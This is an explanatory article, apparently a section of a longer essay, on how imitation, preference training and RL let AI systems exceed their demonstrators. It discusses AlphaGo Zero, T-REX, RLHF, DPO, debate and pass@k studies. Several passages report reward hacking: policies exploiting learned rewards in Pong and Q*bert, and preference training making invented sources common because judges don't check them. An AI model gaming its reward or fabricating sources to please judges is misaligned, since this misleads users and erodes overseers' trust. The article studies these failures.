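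Developers can also put new knowledge into the weights by training a model on its own successful work. Byrnes would count that as continual learning, though he doubts a closed group of models could develop useful new concepts this way. The learning would come from the program that collects the data and updates the weights, so his argument applies only to the frozen copy. How much the frozen copy loses by not learning depends on the task. Byrnes thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century day and night, could do an eight-hour programming job without learning anything new.

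## Going past the demonstrator with assistance, search or an inferred goal

Byrnes's frozen copy can draw only on its recordings. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue that an imitator cannot improve on its expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. That claim is too strong for a vote among several people, which can correct individual errors, but it holds for any errors they share.

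Developers can supply the missing signal by creating a better teacher than any unaided person and training a policy to imitate it, or by inferring the demonstrator's goal and training a policy to achieve more of it.

### Copying a person who has help

Christiano argued on Arbital that demonstrators can use AI systems themselves, so a system that copies them "can radically exceed human capabilities". He was disagreeing with the many AI safety researchers who lost interest in imitation because it seemed unable to go beyond human level.

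His proposal would work like this for a lawyer who has an hour to check whether a long contract contradicts itself:

1. Developers train a model to do what the lawyer does in an hour.
2. The lawyer gets ten copies of the model, gives each a part of the contract, and combines their reports.
3. Developers train a new model to produce the team's final answer directly.
4. The lawyer gets ten copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

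If the copies are perfect and the work divides neatly, the second model does about ten hours' work in one go, and the third about a hundred. The first model doesn't need any skill the lawyer lacks, because its advantage comes from running fast and in many copies. Researchers call step 2 amplification and step 3 distillation.

OpenAI calls this process iterated amplification. At each level of difficulty, the solutions that people and models reach together become the training signal for the next model. If it works, the final system can solve complicated tasks that had no direct training signal at the start.

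Errors can accumulate, though. If the first model handles each part correctly 95% of the time, and the team's answer is right only when all ten parts are, the team succeeds about 60% of the time. If the second model has that same success rate and the next team again needs ten correct parts, that team succeeds about 0.6% of the time. The lawyer can check the reports or give the same part to several copies, but this uses time and copies that would otherwise go to harder work.

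Some work is also hard to divide. If page 40 contradicts page 900 and a different copy reads each page, the lawyer can notice the contradiction only if both copies' reports are detailed enough.

Copying the team may also be harder than copying the lawyer, because amplification widens the gap between the teacher and the learner. A model that can't reproduce the team's best work has the same problem as the robot that couldn't stack blocks quickly.

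The argument for safety is that every model learns to do what a well-meaning person with assistants would do. One objection is that a large team may understand things that none of its members understands, so the members' good intentions may not guide what the team does. A possible reply is that harmful goals come from specific training pressures, and combining well-behaved assistants doesn't create one. That reply works better for step 2 than for step 3, because training in step 3 may introduce faults that no person had.

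### A program that copied its own search

A similar cycle with no person in it has worked very well in the board game Go. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of human games.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds. The simulations favour moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that the program has rarely tried. The program then counts how often it explored each move and turns the counts into a new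 set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do.

The network then learns from the search by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and the last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. The middle term is the cross-entropy from behavioural cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. For example, the network might give a move a probability of 10%, while 960 of the 1,600 simulations explore it. At a temperature of 1, π for that move is 60%, so training pushes the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better first guess and can find even better moves.

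After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games, mostly by amateurs, and tested both networks on professional games:

| | Trained on human games | Trained on its own search |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
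| Error in predicting the winner (mean squared error) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught player was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a different kind of strategy from the one people use.

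The comparison would be fairer if the human-trained network had learned from professionals. It also doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Master, which used human data and the same basic algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 4,858. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185. Both were far above the version that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739.

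The larger network never played as well as the search it was trained to copy. Without any search, it was rated only 3,055, and on this scale even a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins 75% of games. Copying the search improved the network, but the finished program still had to search to play at full strength.

AlphaGo Zero also found moves that nobody had demonstrated. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. This is the "skill discovery" that Abreu and colleagues left out of their three kinds of transcendence.

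The discoveries depended on the rules of Go, which let the program simulate the result of any move exactly and determine who has won. Nobody has comparable rules for contracts or short stories. OpenAI similarly distinguishes AlphaGo Zero's method, which strengthens an existing training signal, from iterated amplification, which has to build one from scratch.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano suggests that researchers could use the similarity to test a candidate method for safe amplification straight away, by building it directly into AlphaGo Zero's design. A commenter warned that an arbitrary training step isn't safe, and thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the plan.

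### Matching an expert without knowing the goal

When no rules determine who has won, developers can try to infer a reward from the demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could drive competently, but doubted that they could specify exactly how a good driver weighs speed against safe distances and lane changes.

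They assumed that the designer can at least list the features that matter, such as being in the middle lane or being too close to another car. The reward in a situation s is then a weighted sum of its features, φ(s), with unknown weights w:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Let μ(π) be the average total of each feature that a policy π collects, with later steps counting for less. The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), where w holds the reward weight of each feature. Two policies with the same μ are equally good whatever the weights are, so the learner can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's μ, without knowing what the expert wants.

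For example, suppose a driver spends 60% of the time in the middle lane and 10% too close to the car in front. If she values time in the middle lane at 1 and time too close at −5, her driving scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Any policy with the same two percentages also scores 0.1, and it would still match her score if the values were 2 and −3.

The algorithm finds such a policy in rounds. In each round, it looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses RL to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a lead greater than a small ε. A suitable random mixture of the policies then performs within ε of the expert under the true weights, even if the algorithm never found them.

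Christiano noted that this method never beats the expert and reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. If the driver gets too close 10% of the time because her attention wanders, the copy will also get too close 10% of the time. His point holds for the mixture of policies, but Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer could test each policy and choose an acceptable one. That policy might drive better than the expert, though the designer's judgement would then add something the demonstrations lacked.

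### Learning from which attempts were better

To outperform the demonstrator, the learner needs to know what the demonstrator was trying and failing to do. Demonstrations alone don't determine this. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, added a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each moment of a recording a reward. If R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of two recordings, the predicted probability that j is the better one is

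exp R(j) / [exp R(i) + exp R(j)]

and training makes this probability high whenever j ranks above i. Reward models for language models commonly use the same formula. T-REX then trains a policy by RL to maximise the inferred reward.

If three recordings show a robot running 10, 20 and 30 metres, ranked from worst to best in that order, an imitator of the best one would aim for 30 metres. A reward that rises with forward speed explains the ranking, and it would also rate a 60-metre run above all three, although nobody has demonstrated one. The ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that would make the recordings equally good.

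Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game from different stages of an RL agent's training. The network saw the screen with the score hidden. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. These are four of the eight results:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
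| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

Most of these demonstrators were poor players, which left much room for improvement. The scores also come from the best of three training runs. The method worked with human demonstrations and rankings too, though less reliably. T-REX beat the best recording by novice human players in three games out of five. When paid online workers ranked the agent's recordings, their rankings matched the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight.

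Other games show how an inferred goal can go wrong. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In Hero, the policy scored nothing. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the real score poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge. None of the demonstrations showed this trick, which happened to earn points.

The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a ranking. It uses differences between demonstrators to estimate how skilled each one is and how likely each action is to be good, then trains a policy by RL to maximise that estimate. An expert still has to label a few actions, because the recordings alone can be enough to separate two kinds of behaviour but not to identify the good one. In simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even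 when each demonstrator acted well just 5% to 15% of the time. Pan and colleagues warn that maximising the estimate may produce a policy that sticks to a few highly rated actions and neglects other good ones.

### Five times the demonstrator's score

An imitator can also go past its demonstrator by exploring. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies to play six Atari games using three rewards at once. The imitation reward is high when a second network can't distinguish the policy's play from the demonstrator's. The curiosity reward is high when the game does something that a model trained on the demonstration fails to predict. The exploration bonus is high when the policy reaches a situation unlike the others it has reached recently.

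The policies averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score. The researchers also tried other combinations of the three rewards:

| Rewards used in training | Average score (demonstrator = 1) |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 |
| Imitation and exploration bonus | 0.64 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 |
| Curiosity and exploration bonus | 4.71 |
| Curiosity (an earlier method) | 4.87 |
| All three | 5.33 |

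Removing the exploration bonus lowered the average score by about a third, from 5.33 to 3.50. Almost two-thirds of that drop came from Q*bert. In Demon Attack, the policies did better without the bonus.

Results varied between games, from 1.13 times the demonstrator's score in Star Gunner to 11.30 times in Q*bert. They also varied between training runs, and in Q*bert the standard deviation over ten runs was larger than the average score.

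The demonstrator was an RL agent, not a human expert. It had trained on the real score for 10 million steps, while the new policies trained for 50 million. Each demonstration covered only a tenth of one life, or about 12 steps in Star Gunner and 200 in Demon Attack. A score of 5.33 therefore means that a policy outplayed an agent with a fifth of its training, after learning from very little of that agent's play.

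Little of the improvement seems to come from understanding what the demonstrator wanted. Curiosity alone reached 4.87, and the quality of the demonstration hardly mattered in Beam Rider, the one game where Zhao and colleagues tested it. Replacing about half of the demonstrator's actions with random ones lowered the average score only from 11,453 to 10,735. The researchers acknowledge that the method relies on tasks where seeking novelty leads to a high score. This is true of many Atari games, where a player who keeps reaching new situations also collects points, but not of a task like delivery driving, where seeking out new places would get the driver lost. The gains were smaller on simulated robots.

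### When the inferred goal is wrong

A slight error in an inferred goal can do more damage than a slight error in imitation. A slightly inaccurate imitator often performs slightly worse than the person it copies, although small errors can compound. But RL trains a policy to maximize the inferred reward, so if that reward is much too high in some situations, training pushes the policy toward them. The largest errors are likely to be in situations that the demonstrations never covered, since nothing in the data corrected them.

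Suppose passengers rank three taxi rides, averaging 40, 50 and 60 kilometres per hour, and prefer the faster ones. A reward that rises with speed fits the ranking perfectly. A policy trained to maximise it might drive through the city at 150, which neither the drivers nor the passengers would accept. The rankings don't reveal this limit because no driver went fast enough to frighten anyone.

A policy that pursues an inferred goal also gives up imitation's promise to act as the demonstrator would, since it can only outperform the demonstrator by acting differently. Some things the demonstrator never did were beyond their ability, and others they would have refused to do. Neither kind appears in the recordings, so a ranking of the recordings can't be used to distinguish the two.

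One way to reduce the risk is to avoid settling on a single goal. *AssistanceZero* extends AlphaZero, a program related to AlphaGo Zero, with a network that predicts a person's actions and rewards. The resulting assistant plans by search while remaining uncertain about what the person wants. In a game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, it outperformed both imitation learning and a standard form of RL. This approach suits tasks where the person is present, because their next actions give further evidence about their goal. It offers less protection if the true goal isn't among those the assistant considers. Developers can also limit how far a policy departs from human behaviour during optimisation, though the policy then improves less.

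## Training on human judgements instead of human examples

Inferring a goal from demonstrations requires someone who can demonstrate the task, and for some tasks nobody can. No person can steer the joints of a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained such a robot by comparing pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* puts this at 900 bits of feedback, since a choice between two clips carries at most one bit.

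### Showing, judging, and judging with help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard it is to get the behaviour people want. On the easiest tasks, such as labelling a picture or picking up a block with a gripper, a person can show the machine what to do, and imitation is enough in principle. On harder ones, such as a backflip, a person can only judge the result. On the hardest, a person can't judge without help, because the behaviour is too complicated or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

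Irving and colleagues compare the first two levels to P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Filling in a huge sudoku may take a very long search, but checking a finished one is easy. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and the paper offers the comparison only as an analogy. In it, an imitator learns to give the answers its teacher could have worked out, while a system trained on judgements can find any answer the judge would accept. The paper adds that an imitator can't go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors", which is how the imitator of several weak chess players beat them all.

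Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* sums up the method as advice to train a network "to imitate human critics, not experts". The reward model learns by behavioural cloning to make the choice a critic would make, and the policy then learns from the reward model's scores. Branwen's own attempt shows how much depends on the quality of the reward model. In a blind comparison after about 7,400 ratings of computer-written music, Branwen preferred the RL version in only 93 of 210 pairs. Branwen suspected that there were too few ratings, since some earlier language tasks had needed up to 60,000.

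### From comparisons to scores

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the formula that T-REX applied to its rankings, known as the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(y) is the reward of an output y, the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 wins 88%. Only the differences matter, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

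For each comparison, let y_w be the winner and y_l the loser. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

− log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

The loss is 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and 2.13 when the loser leads by 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that judges choose at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

They kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, so that the reward model was trained on the policy's latest behaviour. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played endless rallies. With 700 comparisons collected throughout training, the policy nearly matched RL trained on the true score in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed. On Q*bert, the policy never got past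 the first level with human judges, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

### The policy that preference training aims for

Language models usually start from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model after supervised fine-tuning. RL then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E is the average over outputs that π generates, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model has learned to score.

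The best policy has an exact formula. Multiply each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Putting this into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel and leaves

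β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the best choice is the one that brings the KL divergence down to zero, which is π* itself.

Suppose a model ends its stories in three ways, and readers' choices give the endings rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Ending | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 10 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | 7% |
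| A funeral | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 27% |
| An empty house | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 66% |

A lower temperature would have made the wedding more common whether or not readers liked it. Preference training can make even the rarest ending the usual one if readers prefer it, but an ending with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero.

DPO, the method that skips the reward model, uses the same formula in reverse. Since the reward equals β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant for each prompt, and constants cancel in a comparison, the policy can serve as its own reward model. DPO therefore minimises

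− log σ(β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

on the human comparisons, without any sampling from the policy.

### The early comparisons with imitation

Stiennon and colleagues tested preference training on summaries of Reddit posts. They argued that imitation has the wrong objective because it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and because it trains the model to write bad summaries as well as good ones. They fine-tuned models on summaries written by the people who posted, then used about 65,000 comparisons for preference training. Judges preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was only fine-tuned, the figure was 43%.

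The researchers sampled from every model at a temperature of zero, so the imitator already had any benefit from cancelling out random errors. Summary length is a better objection, since it explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. The study also compared training on the judgements of carefully supervised workers with training on summaries by casual Reddit users, so a good part of the advantage may come from better data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

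Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. Their 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000. People preferred InstructGPT to the version with supervised fine-tuning alone 73.4% of the time. The study is better known for showing that a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about how judgements compare with demonstrations.

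InstructGPT had learned from the demonstrations as well as the rankings, so the 73.4% measures what the second stage and its extra data added. That stage also lowered scores on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing ordinary next-token prediction, which is a form of imitation, back into the RL.

### Why a reward model helps at all

Training a reward model on human comparisons and then using RL tends to work better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. This is odd because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the comparisons already contain everything the developer knows about people's preferences. A reward model can lose some of that information but can't add any. The policy's new outputs add no human judgements either, because the reward model scores them.

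Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two methods give the same result. Any policy can act as a reward model by scoring each text with its log-probability, r(y) = log π(y). Suppose the available reward models are exactly those that the available policies define this way. Finding the reward model r̂ that best fits the comparisons is then the same as finding the best-fitting policy π̂, so r̂(y) = log π̂(y). RL maximises this reward plus a bonus for variety, which replaces the KL penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to exp r̂(y), which equals π̂(y), so RL returns the same policy that direct training would have found.

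This holds for any number of comparisons, however well or badly they cover the possible outputs. A second theorem extends the result to training with a reference policy, where RL and DPO reach the same optimum if that optimum is among the available policies. A third shows that one version of a method called SPIN makes, on average, the same updates as supervised fine-tuning. This version treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the model's own attempt as the loser.

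Swamy and colleagues confirmed on the Reddit summaries that practice doesn't match the theorems. They used Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, started the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned network, and trained both on the same comparisons. In the two-stage method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. Direct training ran DPO on the human comparisons with the same settings. The two-stage method did better by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the summaries. The reward model could even improve a policy already trained on the same comparisons with DPO.

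The researchers considered five explanations and found each of them insufficient:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own outputs are valuable in themselves | The scores for these outputs come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Direct training does a worse job of staying near the reference policy | The gap remained when both methods used the same penalty |
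| Extra samples make it easier to find a good policy | Nearly tripling the training set with new samples barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The reward model still improved the DPO policy when every summary in the data came from one policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They were already more accurate on familiar text, which leaves the cause unexplained |

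Swamy and colleagues claim to have shown only that these factors aren't the full explanation. They also propose a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, so a reward model can learn a simple scoring rule from limited data. RL then only has to find the policy that does best by that rule, while direct training has to search through all policies, including many that aren't the best by any simple rule.

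You can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. Computing a reward from a policy only takes a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward means solving the whole planning problem. DPO doesn't avoid that problem, because the score it gives each word depends on everything that could follow.

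Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the gap. In one experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the two-stage method improved on direct training by only about one point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the words match a reference summary. A judge who can apply that measure must already know the reference summary and could write it down. The two-stage method brought no improvement in this experiment. The ROUGE-L result is more convincing, because further direct training still raised the score slightly, so the models still had room to improve. The two-word summaries may have left little room.

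Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries almost as well as larger ones, which supports the explanation. But if the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear with enough comparisons, and it stayed roughly constant across the amounts tested. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is still far too small to show the change. For now, theirs is the best-supported explanation for the results on one task with fairly small models.

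The gap they describe also differs from the one in the backflip example, where people could judge a backflip but couldn't perform one. The judges of the Reddit summaries could presumably have written good ones, but judging summaries was easier for the network to learn than writing them. Preference training can therefore be worthwhile even for tasks that people can demonstrate.

### Preference training as a kind of imitation

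Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that preference training was imitation all along. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for the two-stage method.) They start with policies of the form π_ref(y) exp r(y) / Z and use behavioural cloning to fit them to the answers that judges chose. Leaving out a constant, the loss for a chosen answer is

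− r(y_w) + log Z

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. If the sum includes only the chosen and the rejected answer, with equal weight, the loss becomes

− r(y_w) + log [exp r(y_w) + exp r(y_l)] = − log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

apart from another constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. The RL stage then trains a network to match the fitted policy, using the KL divergence in the opposite direction from supervised fine-tuning.

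On this reading, the demonstrator consists of a model that writes answers and a person who picks the better one. Together they may write much better than the person alone. But the pair lacks the copycat's guarantee of never doing anything its user wouldn't do, because the person chose the behaviour without producing it.

The approximation of Z also makes a practical difference. When a judge picks between two samples from the reference policy, an answer's share of the winners can be at most twice its share of the samples. In the example with the three endings, the empty house would make up 16% of the winners, so a faithful imitator of the winners would produce it 16% of the time. Preference training at β = 1 extrapolates from the judges' choices and aims for 34%.

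DPO departs even further from imitation in practice. Its loss depends only on how much more likely the chosen answer is than the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Xiao and colleagues found that the chosen answers became less likely during DPO training. They link this to weaker reasoning: a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.3% on a set of school maths problems after supervised fine-tuning and 38.7% after DPO. Their own method, which reduced the chosen answers' probability less, reached 49.0%.

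### Pleasing a fallible judge

An imitator makes a mistake about as often as its demonstrators do, but preference training can make a rare mistake common if the judge likes it. Suppose the reference policy invents a convincing source in 1% of its answers, and a judge who doesn't check sources prefers those answers 88% of the time. This preference rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 2. By the formula for π*, the best policy invents a source in 36% of its answers at β = 0.5, and in 97% at β = 0.25.

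Some errors arise because the reward model predicts human judgements imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties. At first, people liked the summaries more. As the penalty fell further, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's ratings dropped, until a higher score meant a worse summary. One bias they identified was towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

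More comparisons reduce these errors, but slowly. In the summary study, doubling the data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. No amount of data corrects errors that the judges make consistently, such as overlooking invented sources or favouring familiar text, because a perfect copy of the judges would make the same errors. Developers can avoid relying on judges only where a program can check the answer.

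Judges also disagree. Nathan Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, objects that a reward model reduces preferences with many dimensions to a single number, although people's preferences drift and depend on how the options are presented. Sometimes no set of rewards can match what most judges prefer. Suppose one reader ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. The model's best fit gives all three poems the same reward, which hides the readers' strong and different tastes.

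For tasks that people can't judge alone, Irving and colleagues propose having two AI systems debate to help the judge. If someone asks where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first system might then point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can assess the passport problem without having had to think of it.

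Debate works if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment did not test how well people would resist a persuasive liar.

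## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained by imitation

When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a reward model. They give a language model a problem and let it reason in writing. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards, and most AI companies now use it to make models good at mathematics and programming. The reward doesn't depend on what any person would have written, so the model could in principle find methods that nobody demonstrated, as AlphaGo Zero did. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models.

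### Counting attempts

If RL gives a model a new ability, the base model should fail at the same problems however often it tries. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^k

of solving it at least once, and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy.

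Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of hard problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RL version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

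To see how this can happen, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. RL raises the figure for A to 60%, but the model stops solving B altogether:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at some problems because it raises the average score over all problems, and habits that help with one problem may displace those needed for another.

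Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but doesn't give it new ones. They found that the base models could already produce the RL models' lines of reasoning. In the same study, distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, did extend what the student could solve.

A base model given hundreds of attempts could find a correct answer by guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of the 25 school maths questions that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one valid solution, as did five out of six from AIME. The base models also caught up in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a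 program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The improvement at k = 1 matters most to someone who asks a chatbot one question. The base model's broader range helps only someone who can pick out the one good answer from 256.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds, but not which of its choices RL improved. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for those choices in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained a copy with RL, without supervised fine-tuning first. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

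The first experiment tested whether RL merely makes the model stick to its most probable answers. Power sampling does this without training, by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This is like lowering the temperature, but applied to complete answers instead of single tokens. On a set of problems easier than AIME, it recovered 18% of the improvement from RL. On AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token.

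The researchers then ran the two models side by side. When both favoured the same next token, the base model sampled as usual. When they disagreed, the researchers used the RL model's favourite, and the base model continued from there. About 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the RL model, and it scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Because there were only 120 problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 109%.

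Each borrowed token becomes part of the text the base model continues, so a few can redirect an entire answer. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

The RL model also had a habit of opening with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues tried giving the base model parts of this behaviour:

| Help given to the base model | pass@1 |
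|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The RL model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

A single word recovered 35% of the improvement. It can't have taught the model any mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve some problems that it usually got wrong.

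The RL model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking its work, while the base model hardly uses the word. Yet forcing it into the base model's answers at fixed kinds of places more than halved the score, which suggests that the RL model learned when a check is worthwhile. These pauses can't explain everything RL added, though. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and the study doesn't establish which of them mattered.

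With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the RL model 61.4%, so the base model had caught up, as Yue and colleagues had also found. The hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is probably real (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be chance. Choosing one of the two models to write each whole answer reached only 61.5%, with the RL model writing 92% of the answers. So RL's better decisions don't have to come with the narrowing that RL brings.

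The hybrid runs two models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute. Zhang and colleagues also say their results don't show RL creating lines of reasoning the base model lacked.

### Why small models may not settle it

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and school competition problems with known answers. Zhang and colleagues cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, whereas the leading systems can work on a problem for hours. RL on that scale may teach models things that don't show up in these experiments.

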